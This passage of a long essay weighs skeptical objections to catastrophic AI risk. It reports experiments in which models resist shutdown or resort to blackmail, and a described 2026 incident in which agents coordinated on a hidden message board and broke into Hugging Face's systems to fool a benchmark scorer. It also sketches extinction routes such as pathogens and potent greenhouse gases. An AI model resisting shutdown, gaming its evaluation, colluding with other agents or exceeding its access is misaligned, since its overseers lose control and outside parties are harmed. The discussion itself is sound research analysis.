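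The larger problem is that research needs experiments as well as researchers. If AI supplied unlimited researchers while the computing power for experiments stayed fixed, Ho and Whitfill's estimates would fall by a factor of three, putting all of them below 1. An $r$ of 1, for example, would become one third, and each doubling would then take four times as long as the last. If sustained progress strictly required more computing power, there would be no explosion at any value of $r$.

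Flaws in their data could bias the estimate of $r$ in either direction. For instance, the data omit the academic research that AI companies draw on. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than the companies' own, so including them would raise the estimate. Ho and Whitfill also warn that the model comes from studies of whole economies, where inputs grow by a few percent a year, and that nobody has tested it on inputs that grow by orders of magnitude. They want experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover.

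### Testing the feedback loop in 2026

The small model assumes that research speeds up in proportion to capability. Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out how much it really speeds up. They looked for the conditions under which acceleration would sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would keep getting faster without growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. Under their condition, progress accelerates on its own if the product of three quantities is greater than 1: the return to research ($r$ in the small model), the gain in research effort from one more ECI point ($g$), and the number of ECI points that come from better algorithms. They set $r$ at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, and they estimate that a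 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. The condition is then $1 \times g \times 6.5 > 1$, so each point has to make research at least 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent a point. In February 2025 it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain from using its Claude models. The best Claude model in the comparison had gained 16 points by then, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent a point ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$). Reaching 15 percent a point would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that AI is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

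This conclusion is fragile, partly because 9 percent is an average. If the first 8 points had added nothing and the last 8 had brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent rate would be 19 percent a point, well over the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If the tenfold estimate is right and research inputs still tripled, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. Some of the uncertainty favors the skeptics. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding work by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, $r$ is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher.

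This also doesn't independently confirm the earlier estimates, because Whitfill co-wrote both papers. Until companies publish what they spend on each research input and measure how much their research speeds up when models improve, the data won't be enough to tell whether the loop can sustain itself.

### Bottlenecks and delays

Thorstad observes that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. If nine tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could happen in AI research, where AI may quickly improve the parts of training whose results are easy to check but contribute little to the other parts. Progress would then come in a "growth spurt" that stalls when it depends on the parts that are hard to check. AI might also lack what researchers call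 taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, and high-quality data might run short.

Another constraint is the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research it makes possible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds this delay to the feedback loop. In the small model with $r = 2$, the sixth doubling takes only about two months. If the delay were three months, the AI would finish that doubling before the previous improvement had begun to help, so the model is least realistic where it predicts the fastest growth.

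Some bottlenecks may ease as AI improves, because better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But this growth depends on investors, power supplies and public consent. At least 20 US data center projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

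### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will transform society, but expect the change to take decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they first published in April 2025, compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. In a follow-up post that May, they argued that AGI is not a milestone, because no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts.

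The essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from its effects. In slides for a talk, Narayanan gives the example of programming. LLMs are the invention, and products such as AI code editors come next. Early adopters then use these products to make simple apps. Later still, people change how they live and work to take full advantage. Tests of a model don't show whether the product will be useful. Each step takes time, which gives institutions a chance to respond. Aalborg University assigns the essay in a course on AI policy and summarizes it as arguing that existing institutions are sufficient to keep AI under human control.

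There is good evidence that AI's economic effects have been slow to arrive. Yotzov and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, surveyed more than 5,000 executives in 2026. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, though the models improved greatly in that time. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years.

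*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This is a fair criticism of the word "normal", but it weakens the practical argument less, which requires only that there be enough time to adapt, whether or not AI resembles electricity.

A harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that some dangers don't require wide adoption. The self-improvement loop could run inside a few companies that adopt their own tools immediately. Cunningham and colleagues model this case, distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. In their model, algorithms can improve ever faster while the rest of the economy hardly changes. The executives would give the same answers in that case as they would if AI progress were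 slow. Someone who wanted to misuse a powerful model also wouldn't have to wait for other firms to adopt it. So slow diffusion is a good reason to expect jobs and schools to change gradually, but it gives little protection against dangers that start in a laboratory or with a single attacker.

### What the forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence is imminent. The experts also disagreed widely with one another.

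The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

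The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it isn't the date by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. On the same condition, the experts' date for a one-in-four chance was 2039, which works out to about 20 percent overall. These figures lend support to the view that AGI is probably decades away, but not to the view that it is safe to ignore until then, since a 20 percent chance within thirteen years is considerable.

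The question is also about what other panelists will conclude, not what each panelist believes. Such questions are easy to misreport. The institute had to correct both its first report and Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* after critics objected to how it had handled the framing of an earlier question.

Forecasters have repeatedly been too cautious about benchmarks. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and domain experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. According to Forecasting Research Institute (2025), AI systems did so in July 2025. When the 2026 panel's survey opened on April 20, METR's time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The panel's median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR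 added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

These misses are a reason to move the panel's AGI date earlier, but they don't show by how much. A forecaster can underestimate progress on tasks with checkable answers and still be right that the remaining parts of professional work are harder. The gap Narayanan describes between models and products is one reason to expect those parts to be harder. The experts who took part in both rounds raised their expectation for AI in 2040 only slightly in nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale of how much a technology matters to society, where electricity is an 8.

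Other forecasters expect much faster progress. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the team behind the AI Futures Model, reports slightly shorter timelines than before. It uses METR's time horizon to help predict when a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without human help will exist by the end of 2028. A smaller survey by METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about a tripling in the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave it a 20 percent chance by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent.

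### How much depends on the date

The "too far away" objection was easier to make in 2016, when over 90 percent of respondents to Etzioni's survey put superintelligence more than 25 years away or ruled it out. The 2026 panel's median estimate for AGI is 24 years away. The definitions differ, so the two results don't measure a change in opinion, but the later estimate makes timing a much weaker reason to postpone safety research.

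Fast progress doesn't show that a powerful system would have goals of its own, that people would fail to control it, or that the result would be catastrophic. Someone who gives each of claims 1 to 4 a probability of 50 percent, then becomes certain of claim 1, raises their estimate of catastrophe from about 6 percent to about 12 percent. For someone who starts with 50 percent on claim 1 but only 10 percent on each of the others, the same change raises the estimate from 0.05 percent to 0.1 percent. Both estimates double, but the two people still disagree by more than a factor of a hundred.

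## Doubts that advanced AI would resist people or escape correction

Many skeptics could accept that very capable AI will arrive soon and still see no danger of a takeover. Some deny claim 2, that AI will pursue goals of its own, because they think a machine only does what its makers built it to do. Others deny claim 3 because they think people could correct or switch off a machine that went wrong. For years both sides argued almost entirely from theory, but since 2025 they have also argued about experiments, and about a serious incident that occurred in July 2026.

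### Tools, drives and products

Skeptics who say that AI can be just a tool think all AI could work like a GPS navigator, which plans a route but leaves the driving to a person. It would assist in a particular domain, and people would be free to ignore its advice. Field found a cluster of experts who see AI as a controllable tool. Yampolskiy replies that the line between a tool and an agent is fuzzy and likely to move as the tool gains abilities. For example, a navigator that also steers the car is already an agent. The skeptics are right that nobody has to build agents, and their argument may still be good advice about what to build. But companies are building agents anyway, so the argument is now a weak prediction of what AI will be like.

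LeCun makes a different argument in a post that Yampolskiy quotes. He writes that evolution gave people the desires to control resources and influence others because these helped them survive, and that there is no reason to build such drives into AI. He mocks the reply that they might appear by themselves, as steps towards whatever goal people set, with the example of a robot sent for coffee that destroys everything in its path and perhaps works out how to prevent anyone from turning it off. LeCun says that to build this robot we would have to be extremely talented engineers but also "extremely stupid and careless", since we would have left out the obvious safeguards.

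LeCun's complaint is fair when applied to thought experiments in which a superintelligence receives only a one-line instruction. But talented people are often careless, as the regular need for software security updates shows. LeCun also assumes that the necessary safeguards are obvious. His point about evolution rules out only one source of dangerous drives, and the people he is answering are concerned about another.

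Yampolskiy also quotes the blogger Alexander Kruel, who argues that market pressure will shape AI because it comes from research and development rather than a random draw from all possible minds. Each new generation has to be better than other products at understanding and doing what people mean, or it won't survive testing and competition. Customers would soon return a cleaning robot that locked the cat in a cupboard to keep the floor clean. Yampolskiy answers that a better product isn't necessarily perfect, and that most software is poor. A more specific weakness is that buyers can reject a product only for faults they notice. The market would do little about a system that behaved well while people were watching it, or about one that did damage before it went on sale.

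### Useful for almost any goal

LeCun mocks the reply known as instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro defended in 2008. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a short version from co-author Russell: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The argument assumes that the machine plans ahead, tries to achieve its goal as fully as it can, and values nothing else that counts against resisting shutdown.

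Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. It challenges a different hope, that a highly intelligent machine would be good, or would at least understand what people meant. A machine could understand that its makers had wanted something else and still pursue its own goal. The thesis assumes that a machine can understand a value without holding it. Because it is only a claim about what is possible, Kruel could accept it and still say that commercial development will produce systems with acceptable goals.

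Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of instrumental convergence slide between claims of very different strength:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, that agents will pursue power, which Bostrom infers from the fact that power is useful. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Defenders of the argument therefore have to show both that power is useful and that the machine would care very little about what it did to people.

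This is a good objection, but Thorstad's scruples come from his upbringing and his species, and whether a machine would have anything similar depends on its training. He grants that training often goes wrong. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But these were very simple systems, and a small misalignment, such as an AI putting slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, is not a catastrophe.

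Thorstad thinks language models are much less likely to make such mistakes. He tried one of Russell's thought experiments on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best. He asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the picture of a superintelligence that takes instructions absurdly literally. It is much weaker evidence about how a model would act, because a model gives up nothing by answering correctly in a conversation, and the orthogonality thesis already allows for a machine that knows the right answer but doesn't act on it.

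Some researchers have tried to prove that machines will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a simplified mathematical model, keeping options open is the best policy under most ways of assigning rewards. Their proof works roughly by counting outcomes. For example, if an agent can end up switched off or in any one of 99 rooms, and it ranks these 100 outcomes in a random order, being switched off comes first only one time in a hundred, so nearly every such agent avoids it.

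Thorstad replies by imagining a place he calls Dreamland, where a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, replaces the single switched-off state, and the agent can never leave. If there are 900 of these states and still 99 rooms, the same count implies that about 90 percent of agents will go and count sheep forever, which would be an easy solution to the whole problem. If that seems absurd, because a sophisticated agent would see that the 900 states are much alike, then the original count doesn't predict behavior either. The count applies to real machines only if training picks their goals more or less at random, which Kruel denies.

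The philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a more mixed conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not predict much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its ultimate goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, instrumental convergence is a poor guide to the systems people can test today, and more useful for systems they couldn't safely test.

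### The off-switch game

If a machine had a reason to seek a person's judgment, it would also have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a small mathematical game to find out when this would be true. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

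Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. A person who always judges correctly will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. A person who errs 20 percent of the time will sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one.

| Robot's choice | Person always judges correctly | Person errs 20 percent of the time |
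|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $0.6(10) - 0.4(10) = 2$ | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | $0.6(10) = 6$ | $0.6(0.8)(10) - 0.4(0.2)(10) = 4$ |

Deferring is best in both columns because the person knows something that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

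But suppose the robot is certain the action is good. Acting at once gives it 10, and deferring to the person who errs 20 percent of the time gives it only 8. More generally, if the robot's confidence is $p$ and the person's error rate is $e$, acting gives it $10(2p-1)$ and deferring gives it $10(p-e)$, so acting is better when $p$ is greater than $1-e$. With this person, the robot stops deferring once it is more than 80 percent sure.

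A machine should sometimes resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. The danger is a machine that is confident but wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds, in a more realistic version of the game, that a machine overseen by a fallible person will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But a very uncertain machine will keep deferring until it is too inefficient to be useful, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017).

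The game supports the skeptics by showing that resistance to shutdown isn't an automatic consequence of intelligence or of having a goal. Under the right conditions, a rational machine prefers to keep its off switch. Higher stakes also give the robot more reason to ask before acting. If the bad outcome were worth −1,000 instead of −10, the robot would act without asking the same fallible person only if it was more than about 99.75 percent sure.

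The worried side can reply that the hardest condition to meet is that the robot aims at the person's good. Suppose the robot has some other aim, acting is worth 10 to that aim, and the person would stop it half the time. Deferring is worth 5 on average, while acting without asking is worth 10. The robot would learn nothing about its own aim from the person's decision, so it has no reason to wait. The game describes how a well-meaning but uncertain machine would behave, but it doesn't explain how to build one.

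Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks a machine need only be moderately well-meaning to accept being shut down. He is answering a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably try to stop anyone pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has asked the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat what it has found, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down would be evidence that the machine's plan might be catastrophic, and a machine that cared at all about people's wishes would have a further reason to comply. Thornley has argued that it would be hard to build an agent that always does what we want. Thorstad replies that his dog doesn't always do what he wants either, but is still no danger to him.

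The comparison with dogs is a little too reassuring, since people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with humans, and owners are usually stronger than their dogs. But it shows what Thornley's theorem leaves out. Anyone who argues from the theorem to catastrophe must also argue that the machine would hardly care about human wishes, even after an emphatic warning.

Thorstad adds that guarding against resistance has a drawback. One proposal is to train agents to have no preference between long and short runs, so that they have no reason to prolong their own. Researchers tested this in a grid where agents collect coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button because a longer run lets it collect more coins. An agent with the new training presses it only about half the time, so it collects fewer. Whether that loss is worth accepting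 depends on how likely dangerous resistance is, so a company that doubts the danger will prefer the agent that performs better.

### Shutdown experiments

The most comprehensive test Thorstad discusses is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous behavior in AI. They gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

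These models had not been instructed to accept shutdown. Adding that instruction reduced the rate of resistance to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 percent when the instruction applied even if shutdown interfered with the task, and 2 percent when it gave shutdown priority over literally everything else.

Thorstad sees little to worry about in this study because it tested only one task, nothing in it would have hurt anybody, and most of the trouble came from one model out of thirteen. He reads the results for the other twelve largely as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems too generous, since the three most capable models resisted almost every time before the instructions were clarified. The pattern among the best models matters more than the average when forecasting how more capable systems will behave.

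Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tried to find the cause. Its researchers rebuilt the test for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter standard, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied 7 percent of the time at first, and 84 percent of the time when warned that it must allow the shutdown. Whenever it failed to comply, it mentioned in its written reasoning that it needed to finish the math or save its progress. The researchers then told it plainly that shutdown took priority and how to carry it out, and it complied in all of 1,000 runs. It still complied every time when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, a threat that would be expected to trigger any survival instinct. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini didn't resist under the same instructions either. All three models always complied when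 the shutdown order came after the math was finished.

These results are strong evidence against a survival drive in this test, but weaker evidence of safety. If a model complies in all of 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent, or about 3,000 failures in a million runs. The researchers don't claim that their instructions would work everywhere. They see the episode as a sign of accident risk, where unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

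A commenter on the post thought the team had overlooked the interesting part, which was that the models had worked out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing their task and had acted on this, as Omohundro's argument predicts. In the commenter's view, an explicit instruction outweighed that reasoning this time, but nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. A member of the team replied that the models were reasoning narrowly about one task, which is different from having a general tendency to preserve themselves. The commenter answered that instrumental convergence never required a general tendency.

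They mostly agree about what happened. Many people concluded from the original reports that models want to live. The experiment undermines that idea, but not Omohundro's actual argument. It also somewhat supports LeCun's view, since an obvious safeguard worked once someone thought of it.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have criticized the wider field of such experiments. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examine claims that AI systems are "scheming", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They compare the research behind these claims to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe caused great excitement by signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee did, and found that the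 trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the scheming research: it relies on anecdotes, it often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, it has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and it describes results in language that suggests beliefs and desires. In a well-known test, a Claude model discovered from fictional emails that the employee about to shut it down was having an affair, and it resorted to blackmail. The researchers who ran the test acknowledge in their supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest that a model that wavers between finishing its math and shutting down may be no more sinister than one that is told to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and wavers between them.

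They don't conclude that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and they say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously. Their criticism of contrived scenarios also applies to results that suggest a model is safe. Gemini's reasoning often treated the shutdown message as part of the puzzle, so its good behavior may not carry over to a situation it treats as real.

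Newer experiments need the same caution. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research into "peer preservation", in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human behavior from their training data or showing something like "AI solidarity". The first explanation is much more modest, but a model that only copied the behavior could still interfere with a shutdown.

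### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No researcher had scripted the attack. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated for METR, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had set up and used a shared message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack.

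The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. A flaw in the benchmark had given many of the agents impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they got them and hoped to find clues on Hugging Face. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't running any such check.

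A skeptic can explain most of this without assuming the agents had a drive for power. OpenAI had set them to hack and had given some of them impossible tasks, and they went after points. They weren't trying to survive, since some deliberately risked or ended their own runs to get information for the group, though recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to lose. The main model involved, which OpenAI calls "highly persistent", was internal, so Kruel could add that the market had never had a chance to reject it. On this view, much of the remedy would be ordinary engineering, such as setting solvable tasks and isolating the agents better.

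People who find the incident worrying accept nearly all of these facts. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They did it because it seemed useful for a goal that was harmless in itself. In this they resembled LeCun's coffee robot, and the engineers who built them were talented but had overlooked some safeguards. The agents' reasoning also showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet over 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began quickly joined in. Thorstad's question to GPT-4o couldn't test whether a model's conduct would match its understanding in this way. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

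On claim 2, the worried reading is stronger if "goals of its own" includes harmful steps that nobody asked for. If the phrase means a lasting desire for power or survival, the incident gives that reading little support. The investigation can't establish how far such behavior would go. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and couldn't question the main model. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded investigating how the behavior arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

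The evidence on claim 3 is mixed. Hugging Face stopped the attack on it by cutting off the agents' access on July 13. But in the off-switch game, the robot proposes its action and waits for an answer. These agents acted without asking, so Hugging Face had to discover the attack itself before it could stop it.

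## Doubts about how bad the outcome would be, and whether it should come first

The break-in at Hugging Face was serious but far from a catastrophe. A skeptic can accept everything the investigators found and still deny claim 4, that losing control would be catastrophic, or claim 5, that the problem deserves priority now. Some skeptics think too many things would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Others think that AI would struggle to wipe out humanity because people are so widely scattered, that nobody can put a meaningful number on the risk, or that the harm AI does today should get money and attention first.

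### A long chain of conditions

Shermer's objection about if-then steps comes from his 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. He takes his example from Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering. In Winfield's chain, people build AI equal to a human, the AI comes to fully understand how it works, it makes itself superintelligent, it starts to consume resources, and people fail to switch it off. Winfield called the risk improbable, though not impossible.

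Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, split the case for concern into six premises about the period up to 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 65% |
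| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Versions that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

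Carlsmith gives each premise a probability of at least 40 percent, but their combined probability is only about 5 percent, so Shermer is right that a conclusion can be much less likely than any of the premises it depends on. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the premises. Someone who is already certain of the first two premises and accepts his original figures for the rest would arrive at an overall estimate of about 10 percent.

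A failed step prevents catastrophe only if every route has to pass through it. Winfield's chain breaks if AI never understands its own workings, but Carlsmith's doesn't require that or self-improvement. Even Carlsmith's chain leaves out some routes. Someone might release a power-seeking system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity even if there was little money in it. He therefore treats his figure as a lower bound for power-seeking AI. The figure also excludes people using AI as a weapon. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists that and loss of control as the two broad paths that experts worry about.

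A chain of conditional probabilities is also easy to get wrong, because the steps are related. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of three remaining steps towards catastrophe has an 80 percent chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10 percent chance. Each step then has a 45 percent chance overall, and multiplying as if the steps were independent gives $0.45^3$, or about 9 percent. The right answer is $0.5(0.8^3) + 0.5(0.1^3)$, or about 26 percent, because the first step happening is evidence that AI is hard to control, which makes the others more likely. Carlsmith's figures are meant to allow for this, but he warns that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true.

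Another possible bias is that people hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the overall probability. To check for this, Carlsmith cut the argument to three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He also reworded the premises as reasons to expect that things will be fine, with the same result. He admits that these checks are weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also acknowledges that most of the people he discusses the subject with are worried about it. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 percent.

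Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that this kind of uncertainty should make us less worried. He puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent, and thinks we more likely than not live in a world where it is below 3 percent. The second claim is compatible with Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 percent. If there is a 90 percent chance that the true risk is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 41 percent, we probably live in a low-risk world, but the overall chance of catastrophe is still 5 percent. People who must act without knowing which world they are in should use the overall figure.

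The chain objection works best against people who are nearly certain of doom. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examines two predictions, both published that year, that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. He traces both to a three-link chain: an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment. Even if each link were 97 percent likely given the ones before, the conclusion would be only 91 percent likely, and few people could defend 97 percent for any link.

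This argument is much weaker against someone who puts the risk at 5 percent, which is already reason enough to worry. Shermer's column adds that apocalyptic predictions have a success rate of zero. That record is a good reason to distrust people who make such predictions, but it could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

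RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are so adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They defined extinction as the death of every human being and asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

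An AI probably couldn't cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, they could not hit everyone or irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease is more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand would be enough to revive the species. Even one that killed 99.9999 percent would leave about 8,000. But the team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100 percent of people, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves.

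The third scenario was climate change. Extra carbon dioxide wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can produce much more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would make all of Earth uninhabitable.

The team's hypothesis did not hold up well, since two of the three threats could in principle kill everyone. But they found that extinction would be extremely difficult to cause and couldn't happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating after society collapsed. If it lacked any one of these, it would fail. A human could supply the objective. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*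 (2025) concludes that AI is unlikely to wipe us out on its own at present, but could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* disputes the assumption that an AI would have to kill everyone quickly. It argues that an AI in permanent control could force some people to kill others and would have billions of years to find any survivors, so isolated communities would only delay extinction. This is a fair answer to RAND's pandemic scenario, but it assumes that the AI has already taken permanent control, and a skeptic about claim 4 can doubt that this would ever happen.

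Carlsmith gives that skeptic some of the best arguments. He points out that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and far less serious than the disempowerment of humanity. An AI seeking power would need computing resources, and the factories that make chips cost billions of dollars. It would also need to be good at hacking relative to the defenses of its time, which other AI systems might have strengthened. A series of frightening failures could also lead to recalls, laws and international agreements. For these reasons he gave premise 5 a probability of only 40 percent. He didn't go lower because a system might behave well until it was strong enough to win, and careful companies may lose out to careless ones.

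Claim 4 doesn't require extinction. A nuclear war started by an AI would be a catastrophe even if a billion people survived it, and Carlsmith's premises end with people alive but permanently out of power. RAND's findings are a good reason to be careful with the word "extinction", but a weaker reason to think the outcome would be tolerable. Vermeer doesn't think it would be tolerable. He rejects shutting AI development down, because people care a lot about its likely benefits, but he supports AI safety research, better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons and restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases. His objection to a shutdown is a judgment about what is worth risking and doesn't follow from the team's physical analysis.

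### Whether the probabilities mean anything

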